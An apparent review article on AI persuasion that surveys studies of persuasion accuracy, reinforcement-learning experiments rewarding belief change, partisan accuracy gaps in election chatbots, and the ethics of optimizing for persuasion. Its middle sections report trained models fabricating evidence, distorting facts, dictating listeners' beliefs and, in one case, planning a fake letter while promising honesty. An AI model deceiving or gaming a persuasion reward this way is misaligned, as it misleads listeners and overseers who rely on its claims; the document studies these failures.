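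Correct answers also lost their advantage over wrong ones when the advisor only stated an answer instead of arguing for it in conversation. The observed advantage was larger for human advisors, who succeeded 65% of the time with correct answers and 33% with wrong ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time in the same experiment. This difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that truth matters less as persuaders get better.

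The truth itself may not have helped the models. A model may argue better for the answer it would have given anyway, which is usually the correct one. GPT-4.5 also abandoned its position in some conversations, almost always when it was defending a wrong answer. Without those conversations, the pooled advantage narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), though its link with confidence remains.

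People were also bad at learning which assistants to distrust. In one experiment, an assistant that had been wrong on four questions in a row talked 48% of people out of a correct answer on the fifth. An assistant that had been right four times did so for 38%, and the difference could be due to chance. When participants saw the correct answer after each question, the figures were 21% for the assistant that had been wrong and 67% for the one that had been right. People rarely get that kind of feedback on political arguments.

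### From factual questions to policy opinions

Experiments on conspiracy theories and quiz questions cannot show that the truth has an advantage in shaping policy opinions, which depend partly on values. The findings apply more directly to the factual beliefs behind an opinion. People may still do worse with those beliefs than in the quiz experiments, because they can sometimes work out a probability question in their heads, but few can check a statistic about Swedish emissions without looking it up.

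Costello and colleagues also chose participants who were unsure about a theory, while many voters have firm views and some reason to look for flaws in the other side's case. Jones and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to subjects such as politics and ethics, where people's views are often part of their identity. The correlations from the 2025 and 2026 studies are weaker evidence about causation, but they come from arguments about policy.

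A truth constraint would probably reduce persuasion less in politics than it did for conspiracy theories, because most serious policy positions have plenty of true claims in their favor. A truthful model could therefore still argue effectively for net zero with one voter and against it with the next, so the constraint would also do less to limit one-sided persuasion.

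## What happens when a model is rewarded for changing beliefs

Reinforcement learning can make a model more persuasive by rewarding it whenever a listener's belief moves in the intended direction. If the reward ignores how the model changed the belief, training can also teach the model to make things up. The most direct tests of this used other language models as listeners.

### A reward for belief change alone

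Suppose that a listener's belief in a claim is a number from 0 to 1. Call it μ₀ before the conversation and μ_T after the model has sent T messages. The simplest reward for persuasion is

reward = μ_T − μ₀

If a voter's belief that a policy will work rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the model's reward is 0.2, whether it cited a real trial of the policy or invented one. If an invented trial would raise the belief to 0.7 when a real one raises it only to 0.6, the reward for inventing it is 0.3, and training will favor invention.

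A constrained version adds a minimum standard of conduct:

maximize μ_T − μ₀, subject to L ≥ L₀

Here L is a score for how well the model behaved in the conversation, and L₀ is the lowest acceptable score. L is harder to measure than belief because a listener can report a belief as a number, while developers have to decide what counts as misconduct and then detect it in thousands of conversations. If the detector misses a fabrication, the model still receives the full reward.

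*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a more detailed belief reward, which the model receives after every turn, based on changes in a simulated listener's internal probabilities.

### Training a model to win convictions

Finding out whether a model has invented a political claim requires a fact-check. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using criminal trials with a fixed list of evidence. The trials took place at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues had already divided the transcripts into separate items of evidence for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026).

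A small model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. In each of three rounds, the prosecutor wrote an argument of about 500 words, and the juror replied with the probability that the defendant was guilty. A "neutral" juror started at 50% and a "stubborn" one at 10%. The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented.

Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. At each of 100 training steps, the model argued the same case several times. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward for each attempt depended only on the juror's belief. Training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If four attempts received 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the average would be 0.4, and only the last would exceed it. If that attempt relied on an invented confession,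 the model would become more likely to invent confessions.

Training made both models much more persuasive. Against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. This juror started out 10% sure of guilt, so a shift of 0.86 left it 96% sure on average.

Fabricated claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6. The smaller model fabricated something in nearly every game after training against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games after training against the neutral one. Both models also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what probability to assign.

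One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first round, the juror put the chance of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no confession. The trained prosecutor then produced a handwritten note from one defendant ("I took the clothes") and surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the case dates from the Victorian or Edwardian era, before surveillance video existed.

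Wei and colleagues also tested the same models outside the courtroom, as a seller persuading someone to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. The models had not trained on either task, but they made substantially more fabricated claims than before the courtroom training, and the larger model made more than twice as many.

To see what the reward favored, the researchers analyzed 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they considered acceptable and 11 misconduct. After adjusting for the case, prompt and model, they found that misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger belief shift. Some acceptable strategies, including logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts. Honest arguments could therefore earn a high reward too, but nothing in the reward favored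 them over dishonest ones.

### Deception and hallucination

A model that fabricates a claim may be deceiving, if it recognizes that the claim is unsupported, or hallucinating, if it doesn't. To find out which was happening, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked all three versions of the model whether each claim was a true fact about the case.

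The researchers asked in two ways. In one, the model saw only the case background, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they returned the model to the point in the trial just before it made the claim, and a judge ordered it to answer truthfully.

The claims from late in training were easier to recognize as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. But on a fixed set of claims, later versions of the model mistook more of them for facts than earlier versions did. The models also made more mistakes in the prosecutor's role than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication comes from hallucination rather than deliberate deception.

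The test outside the role is good evidence for this conclusion, because the model had the full list of evidence and no case to win. The result from inside the role is harder to interpret, because a model trained to win convictions might keep lying when the judge questions it, so a wrong answer could also be deception. And a model that recognizes a false claim when asked may not have recognized it while writing the argument.

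### Training against misconduct

Teaching a model to recognize fabrications doesn't stop it from using them when they are still rewarded. The researchers added a second training task in which the model had to tell real evidence from fabricated claims and from evidence with one detail changed. The model became almost perfect at this, yet committed about as much misconduct in the trials as before.

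They also tried three more direct remedies. Guidance was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 bad ones. Clean demonstrations were 614 games without detected misconduct, which the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. These came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger commercial model. The last remedy was a penalty in the reward:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × (number of kinds of misconduct used)

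| Remedy | When measured | Fall in kinds of misconduct per game (4B / 8B model) | Gain in belief shift (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before reinforcement learning | 6% / 14% | – |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 19% / 27% | – |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | 45% / 16% | – |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | 57% / 55% | 27% / 26% |
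| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | After 200 steps | 72% / 61% | 31% / 49% |

When the reward still measured only belief change, the models soon returned to misconduct despite guidance and demonstrations, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one game, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would present a letter that wasn't in the evidence, then promised there to make no false claims.

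Combining guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty worked best. In the researchers' tests, it gave the small models a balance of persuasion and conduct comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But it made them much less persuasive than training on belief change alone, which had increased the belief shift by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, though from a different starting prompt.

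Penalties reduced coercion, such as dictating the juror's belief, more than they reduced false or distorted claims. The reward formula may be part of the reason, since a fabricated confession that raises the juror's belief by 0.5 still earns a reward of 0.2 after the penalty. The penalty also counts kinds of misconduct rather than individual claims, so it doesn't increase when a model makes more false claims after the first. A penalty for each false claim might work better.

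The measured improvement may also be too large. The same Qwen model played the juror, detected misconduct for the penalty and counted misconduct in the final tests, so a prosecutor that learned to write fabrications this model misses would appear to have improved. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts in 30 games, but they could already see those verdicts, and the penalized models in the sample were only halfway through training.

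The standard of conduct was also fairly permissive. Acceptable strategies included time pressure and appeals to fear or guilt. The list of misconduct didn't include leaving out inconvenient evidence, so the penalty did nothing to discourage misleading jurors with true but selective statements. In the case of the sailor's bag, a penalized prosecutor brought the stubborn juror to 82% in two rounds without inventing a confession, but it never mentioned in those rounds that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into her room herself.

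### Training a model to win votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, write short campaign speeches from the biographies of real congressional candidates. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the biographies. Twenty voters simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between pairs of speeches, and the researchers trained each model to imitate the winning speeches. In a second version, they also trained each model to predict the voters' comments.

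| Model and training | Vote share against the untrained model | Speeches with unsupported numbers | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, winning speeches | 52.4% | 7.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, winning speeches and comments | 53.0% | 7.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 5.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama, winning speeches | 54.2% | 6.4% | 24.5% |
| Llama, winning speeches and comments | 54.9% | 6.4% | 25.0% |

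El and Zou's abstract combines results from two different models when it reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Llama gained 4.9 points of vote share, with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. Qwen showed the 22.3% and 12.5% increases, but gained only 2.4 points in that version of the training.

The increases are also small in absolute terms. In the case of the 22.3% rise, the number of speeches containing unsupported numbers went from 58 of 1,024 before training to about 71 after. A difference that small could easily be chance, though all four comparisons in the table went the same way. "Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the biography, so the measure includes true numbers from elsewhere and misses false claims without numbers.

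The result depended on who the voters were. The original voters had short biographies, some taken from fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When the researchers replaced these with profiles giving age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the trained models gained even more votes on average, but disinformation didn't rise (0.0% average change). Populist language still rose by 19.3%.

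The same training had mixed effects on social media posts and sales pitches. After training, Qwen's posts about news articles got 7.5 points more likes than those of the untrained model, but the share with unsupported numbers rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts also became more popular, while the share with unsupported numbers fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose for both models but stayed below 3%.

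El and Zou tested only the sales result with human listeners. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56%), almost exactly the gain among simulated customers. This suggests that training on simulated listeners can make a model more convincing to people, at least about electronics. The study didn't test whether the misrepresentations appealed to human customers, and it included no human voters.

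### From simulated listeners to voters

Training a model to persuade a simulated listener teaches it what persuades that listener. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how closely eight models' reactions match people's, using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The models read 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair containing one reply that changed the poster's view and one that didn't, and judged whether each reply would have changed it. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

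People might not do much better, since readers also differ in what convinces them. But models usually gave more weight than people did to credentials and expert sources when a reply combined them with other appeals. A model trained to persuade such listeners could learn to invent experts, even if real voters would be less impressed. In one of the Old Bailey cases, the trained prosecutor invented a forensic document examiner.

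People also change their minds at different times in a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed it early and then partly reverted. Ordinary language models playing the listener didn't reproduce these patterns well, and Moore and colleagues warn that studying simulated listeners may reveal only quirks of the simulation.

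The Old Bailey juror was especially easy to sway with fabricated evidence because it was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out, but that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true". A juror who believes this should be swayed by a written confession. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), the source of the house and nutrition tasks, similarly models a listener who assumes that almost everything the speaker states is true. Voters have no such guarantee, but people in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims, so their doubts may protect them less than one would hope.

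The juror model may also have changed its estimates too readily when instructed to. Telling it what probability to assign was among the strategies most strongly associated with belief change, perhaps because language models learn to follow instructions. Telling a voter to become 98% certain might only annoy them.

A courtroom case with a fixed list of evidence also provides little material for arguments. The case of the sailor's bag had seven items of evidence for three 500-word arguments, and any new fact counted as a fabrication. Most policy debates offer far more material, so the courtroom results apply better to a model defending a position with little evidence than to policy debates in general.

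The size of the trained models matters too. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but the leading commercial models are far more capable. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes about which evidence is on the list, and so hallucinate less, but it might also be better at finding persuasive lies.

### What a study with human listeners would have to show

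No experiment has trained a model's weights on changes in human opinion and then measured both persuasion and accuracy. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a model on arguments ranked by how far they had moved real readers, but didn't measure the accuracy of what it wrote. The reward model in the 2025 study, trained on conversations with people, slightly reduced the Llama models' accuracy, but it only selected among drafts and didn't change the models' weights.

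A fuller test would start with one competent chatbot and train two copies of it. One copy would earn reward only for changing people's opinions, and the other would also lose reward for each false claim. New participants would discuss political issues with the original or one of the copies, chosen at random. Fact-checkers would rate the claims without knowing which version made them.

The copy trained only on opinion change would support the conclusion from the simulations only if it persuaded people better than the original, made more false claims, and was less accurate in conversations with similar numbers of claims. The last condition is needed because training might only have taught the copy to make more claims, which can lower accuracy even if training didn't favor false ones. Researchers could test whether the false claims changed minds by replacing them with true claims of similar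 length and relevance and measuring how much of the effect remained.

Comparing the two trained copies would show how much the penalty reduces persuasion. This comparison would need the most participants, because the difference might be only about one point on the 0–100 scale. If final opinions have a standard deviation of 28 points and correlate at 0.9 with opening opinions, it would need about 2,300 people per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

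## Accuracy when arguing for the left and for the right

Models can also be less accurate when arguing for one political side than for the other. Lin and colleagues ran experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In all three countries, chatbots supporting the candidate further to the right made more inaccurate claims. The gap was large in the United States but only a few points in Canada and Poland.

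Such a gap describes what certain models wrote when researchers told them to support a candidate, not which side is right. A model can use real or invented statistics to defend either a good policy or a bad one, and many political disagreements are about values, which fact-checking can't settle.

### The election experiments

The American experiment ran from August 22 to September 5, 2024. Each of its 2,306 participants chatted for three rounds with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Some participants discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them, and others the personal quality they most wanted in a president, such as integrity or competence. GPT-4o, prompted to be respectful and fact-based, wrote the messages with the help of a web search. In Canada and Poland, everyone discussed a policy issue.

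| Election | Candidates | Participants | Models | Difference in candidate preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris, Trump | 2,306 | GPT-4o with web search | 2.9 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney, Poilievre | 1,530 | GPT, DeepSeek, Llama | 10.0 |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 2,118 | GPT, DeepSeek | 9.9 |

The last column shows the difference between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's, on a scale from 0 (strong support for the first candidate) to 100 (strong support for the second). These experiments had no neutral control group, so the figures aren't comparable with effects measured against one. If both chatbots worked equally well, each moved people by about half the amount shown. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard prompt. In Poland, removing personal tailoring or the detailed advice on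 how to persuade made no clear difference.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the United States because voters had already heard a great deal about Trump and the country has only two main parties. Another possible reason they give is that the American chatbots had conflicting instructions for a rival's supporters, to win them over and to discourage them from voting. The discouragement did not measurably change how likely people said they were to vote. About a third of the change in candidate preference remained after an average of 41 days.

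### The size of the gap

A model from the search company Perplexity looked up the chatbots' statements online and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. The scores below for Canada and Poland are derived from the study's regressions and apply to the standard prompt.

| Election and model | Candidate further left | Candidate further right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-4o with web search | – | – | 22.5 points |
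| Canada, GPT | 82.4 | 79.5 | 2.9 |
| Canada, DeepSeek | 79.7 | 77.5 | 2.2 |
| Canada, Llama | 83.1 | 81.7 | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Poland, GPT | 82.9 | 75.3 | 7.6 |
| Poland, DeepSeek | 80.4 | 75.4 | 5.0 |

Lin and colleagues tested whether the American result was peculiar to one system by giving 12 other models the opening messages of 400 participants and scoring the models' first replies for accuracy. The models, from several companies, included Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. All 12 were less accurate when supporting Trump, by an average of 48.7 points.

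First replies probably exaggerate the accuracy gap between arguments for the left and for the right. In the fitted trend for the original American conversations, the pro-Trump chatbot's accuracy rose from about 53 in its first message to 83 in its fourth, while the pro-Harris chatbot's rose only from 88 to 92, so the gap shrank from about 35 points to 9 within a few minutes.

David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the 2025 *Science* study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that fact-heavy chatbots become inaccurate because they run out of true claims. If so, accuracy should have fallen over the conversation, which is the opposite of the trend here. Four messages may be too few for a model to run out, but a shortage of true claims can't easily explain why the first message was the least accurate.

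The gap also depended on the prompt. In Poland, it was about 6 points with the standard prompt and 12 when the chatbot didn't tailor its arguments to the listener. The researchers acknowledge in the published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that they hadn't planned any of these accuracy comparisons in advance.

### Persuasiveness and political leaning

A model that argues less accurately for one side isn't necessarily more or less persuasive for that side. The pro-Trump chatbot was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than the pro-Harris one. After the conversation, the share of people who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 1.4 percentage points for Trump and 2.1 for Harris. Lin and colleagues report a similar pattern in Canada and Poland.

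Conversations about policy were also more accurate and more persuasive than those about character. The two American chatbots' audiences ended up about 3.8 points apart after discussing policy and 1.9 points apart after discussing character. This fits the other evidence that false claims don't usually persuade better than true ones, although conversations about policy and character differ in many ways besides accuracy.

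In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, newer models were more persuasive when they argued for liberal positions, but the difference may come from which listeners heard each side.

A model's own political leaning is a separate matter and shows in its answers when nobody has assigned it a side. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated chatbots' answers to political prompts from Reddit users. For every model except Grok, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did.

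Results from other tests differ on whether Grok leans left or right. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than exclusively right-leaning ones. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left-leaning side in the rest. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Grok's biased answers mostly favored the right.

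Models don't always favor the left outside the United States either. When Danish researchers asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, the chatbots too often recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates, and the right-wing Liberal Alliance (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, 2026).

### Particular candidates or a general pattern

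Each election provided only one candidate on each side, so the gap could come from the individual candidates. Praising Trump's integrity, for example, is a different task from defending Poilievre's housing policy. The gap was about ten times as large in the United States as in Canada, and a general weakness in arguing for the right would not easily explain that difference. In the American first messages, the gap was also larger for personal qualities (about 38 points) than for policy (31), which would be expected if some of it came from Trump himself.

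On the other hand, all three gaps went in the same direction. If each were equally likely to favor either side, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so three elections are weak evidence of a general pattern.

Policy issues would be a better test, because they don't depend on one politician's record. Lin and colleagues studied a 2024 ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. The median accuracy score was 90, and the chatbots for and against legalization differed by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The chatbots were also very persuasive. Among people without extreme views, those who talked with the "yes" chatbot ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those who talked with the "no" chatbot. Legalization is usually a liberal cause, but it divides the parties less clearly than a presidential race does, so this one measure can't show that the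 gap is absent on issues in general.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues covered far more issues, so its accuracy scores, broken down by which party each stance was closer to, would be much stronger evidence than results from a single ballot measure.

### Text the models learned from

If the right-leaning text a model learned from contains more false claims, the model may repeat those claims when it argues for the right. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* connects the accuracy gap to research showing that right-leaning members of the public and party elites share more inaccurate information online.

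The people who decide what counts as inaccurate may lean left, which could bias such research. A 2024 study by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues cite, addressed this objection by examining 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Conservatives shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or only Republicans, judged the sites' quality. However, the study measured links to unreliable sites, and an article on such a site can be true. People who share political links on Twitter may also differ from the people who wrote the text that models learn from.

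Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who reviewed the election study for *Nature*, favor this kind of explanation. In a commentary quoted in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". All 12 additional models showed the gap, which supports this explanation because companies train their models on much of the same text.

If faulty knowledge is the cause, access to better sources should help. GPT-4o averaged 54 for accuracy by itself and 66 as part of the study's web-search system on the same participants' opening messages. The first-message gap was also smaller with that system (about 35 points) than among the 12 other models (48.7). But Perplexity supplied both the search and the fact-checker, so statements based on its search results may have scored well partly because the checker found the same pages.

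The sharing research alone can't explain why the gap was much smaller in Canada and Poland, or absent for psychedelics. To explain the difference between countries, the imbalance would have to be much worse in text about Trump than in text about Canadian or Polish candidates. That is possible, but nobody has measured it in the training data.

### Training that favors one side

Post-training might also create the gap. If people reward left-leaning answers more often, a model could get less training in making a careful conservative case, and so make a poor one when asked. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) offers some support for the first part of this explanation. It examined 18 models and found that they preferred the Democratic presidential candidate more strongly after instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

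The second step is less certain, because a model's preference for one side doesn't show that it lacks information about the other. A model that picks Harris when asked to vote may still have accurate information about Trump's record. Grok-2 showed the accuracy gap too, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, since later versions of Grok have also given many left-leaning answers.

The Polish results are also hard to explain this way. GPT had a larger accuracy gap between the two candidates than DeepSeek did, but only because it was more accurate when supporting Trzaskowski. The two models were equally accurate when supporting Nawrocki. Training could still have caused the difference, but GPT doesn't seem to have had worse material for the right than DeepSeek had.

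### Whether the fact-checker is biased

Some of the gap may come from how Perplexity's model scored the statements. In the 2025 study, the scoring model rated one extracted claim at a time. In the examples Lin and colleagues published, their checker rated whole passages, which mixed facts with praise and opinion. One of the paper's referees asked whether "Trump managed the pandemic effectively" would count as a factual claim.

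The checker gave several passages low scores more for being one-sided than for being false. A passage crediting Trump's tax reforms and focus on jobs with substantial growth got 25 out of 100. The checker's stated reasons were that much of the growth continued a trend from the Obama years and that the passage left out criticisms. But it gave 100 to a passage that cited accurate polling figures about female presidents and called Harris a compelling choice for voters who want honest leadership. It also gave the pro-Harris chatbot some low scores, including 0 for a passage praising her transparency, and 25 for one praising her consistency, because she had changed her position on several issues. These examples can't show how often the checker treated the two sides differently.

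Results from the chatbots that avoided facts also raise doubts. In Canada, the gap grew from about 2 points with the standard prompt to 7 when the prompt told the chatbot not to use specific facts. A fact-checker has little to check in a conversation with almost no facts, so many of those scores must reflect how it judged vague praise. In Poland, though, the gap was about the same with or without facts.

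In one of two tests of the checker, Lin and colleagues had a Perplexity model rate 207 web articles that three professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, compared with 0.62 among the professionals. This shows that the model can judge news articles well, but campaign arguments are different, and the test used a newer Perplexity model than the one that scored the chatbots.

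The second test tackled political bias directly. The researchers showed 80 of the chatbots' statements, with the checker's verdicts, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. About 20 people rated their agreement with each verdict on a six-point scale. Each verdict's average rating was above the midpoint of 3.5, with averages ranging from 3.63 to 5.46. Lin and colleagues conclude that bias in the checker can't explain the gap.

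This is good evidence that the verdicts weren't absurd, but it doesn't show that they were neutral. The raters saw each verdict and its reasons before giving their opinion, and seeing them may have swayed the raters. A combined average can also hide a partisan split. If Democrats averaged 5 and Republicans 3, the result would be 4, which counts as agreement even though Republicans disagreed. And someone can agree that a statement is misleading but still think 25 out of 100 is too low. A stronger test would have people from both parties score the statements without seeing the AI's verdict.

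Still, if the checker rated all right-wing claims too low, the gap should have been large in Canada as well. Any bias big enough to explain the American result would have to be specific to Trump.

### Separating the explanations

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results:

| Main cause | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Text the model learned from | The gap exists before post-training and shrinks when the model receives reliable sources for both sides |
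| Post-training | The gap is small at first and grows with post-training |
| Particular candidates | The gap varies within each party and sometimes reverses |
| The fact-checker | The gap shrinks when politically mixed experts score the same claims without seeing the AI's verdicts |

One experiment could test most of these predictions. It would use two versions of an open model with the same initial training but different post-training, as the 2025 study did with Qwen. Both versions would argue for many candidates from each party and for both sides of many policy issues, with a file of reliable sources half the time. Experts from both parties would then score each claim separately for accuracy, excluding opinions.

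An automated checker needs a separate test for partisan bias, because real politicians differ in their records as well as their parties. Researchers could invent a politician, write a full voting record, and ask the checker to score statements about it. They would label the politician a Democrat in half the trials and a Republican in the rest. Since only the label would change, any consistent difference in the scores would be bias.

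## Whether models should be optimized for political persuasion

Optimizing a model for political persuasion means training it, or choosing among models, prompts or draft replies, based on how much the output changes people's opinions. This differs from letting a model write an argument on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a speech in favor of net zero gets a draft to edit and deliver under their own name, and nobody feeds the audience's reaction back into the model, as was done for the reward model in the 2025 study.

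Some cases are less clear. A campaign that tests ten prompts on voters and keeps the most persuasive one is optimizing for persuasion, even though the model's weights stay the same. A company that trains its chatbot to be helpful and makes it more persuasive in the process is not optimizing for persuasion, unless it measures persuasion and picks the higher-scoring version.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

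Whether a model should be optimized for political persuasion depends partly on how it changes minds. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard classification of influence. Coercion relies on threats or incentives that a person can't resist, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion, which can be rational or manipulative, shapes a belief or action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

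They call a model's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behavior by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which gives people false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. Making someone feel guilty can be another, even if everything they believe afterwards is true.

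Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Michael Klenk argues that it needn't be hidden, and a guilt trip can work on someone who recognizes it. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, by working outside a person's awareness, from influence that counters reason, by stirring up a feeling that the person notices but that goes against their considered judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of manipulative output, which suits language models because it is hard to show that a model intended anything.

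According to Blumenthal-Barby, the standard view in medical ethics has been that rational persuasion is always permissible because it treats people as capable of reasoning. Manipulation is usually considered wrong in itself, though Robert Noggle notes that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong. Both judgments are about how people are persuaded, and even rational persuasion can lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone gives sound reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

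Fear is a reasonable response to a reliable flood warning, so the distinction isn't between facts and feelings either. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body, perhaps in the same session.

### Hard cases

A campaign's chatbot can misrepresent net zero using only true, relevant claims if it mentions only the benefits. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, has a workable test for this. The test counts an omission as deceptive if it creates a materially false impression, judged against reference material that the auditors supply. An answer that is merely incomplete doesn't count, and the auditors don't have to prove intent, because they can't determine it from a transcript.

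By that test, a chatbot that openly represents the campaign may list the benefits of wind power. But suppose a voter asks whether bills will rise, and the chatbot's reference material includes a reliable forecast that they will. Replying only that wind farms are cheap to run would be deceptive. Paltering also fails the test, though people often disagree about which statements are misleading, as the coders of the quiz-question conversations did.

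Persuasion that relies on making more claims than a listener can check is harder to classify. In the 2026 study, the AI made about 37 claims in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A listener who spent two minutes checking each claim would need more than an hour. Whether this is rational persuasion depends on why it works, which the researchers couldn't determine. Listeners who are moved by the facts themselves are responding to reasons, but if they are impressed by the number of claims, the model is exploiting a mental shortcut, which counts as manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The same conversation could therefore be rational persuasion for one listener and manipulation for another.

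A chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories does good because someone has chosen false theories for it to argue against. It mostly uses true evidence and leaves people with more accurate beliefs. But a reward for lowering belief doesn't guarantee that the theories are false, and a model trained only on that reward would learn to argue just as hard against the few that are true, like the 2% that passed the fact-check in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

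### The case against

Most of the arguments against optimizing models for persuasion come from researchers who do not call for a ban. They object to what the training rewards, and they worry about who could catch the model's errors and who would control the model. Philosophers also object to how optimizing for persuasion treats the listener.

**A reward for changing opinions doesn't depend on whether the arguments are true.** In the simulated trials by Wei and colleagues, models could earn the reward with either honest arguments or fabricated evidence. Even Stafford, a cognitive scientist who welcomes persuasive models, thinks the 2025 results sound like the formal definition of bullshit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

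Developers can reply that they can penalize false claims as well as reward persuasion. Even without a penalty, some optimization seems to do little damage to accuracy, as when a reward model picked commercial models' replies in the 2025 study. So the argument should rest on a weaker premise, that optimization encourages dishonesty when dishonesty makes a model more persuasive and nobody penalizes it. This is still a serious worry in politics, because a campaign has much more reason to measure opinions than to fact-check its own chatbot.

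**Audiences can't screen out false claims.** Argyle's 2025 commentary in *Science*, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, starts from an ideal associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which people change their minds only because of the better argument. Argyle points out that this requires reliable information about many positions, and considers political decisions based on fabricated information a fundamental threat to democratic legitimacy, particularly if the fabrications favor one side. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) conclude that if audiences can't tell which claims are false, accuracy depends on the people who build and deploy the models.

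Stafford answers that people don't need to check every claim, because they can stop trusting a source that proves unreliable. Books full of lies have existed for thousands of years, and readers haven't become helpless. A model that lies should lose its persuasive power in the same way, especially during an election, when the other side has a strong incentive to expose it.

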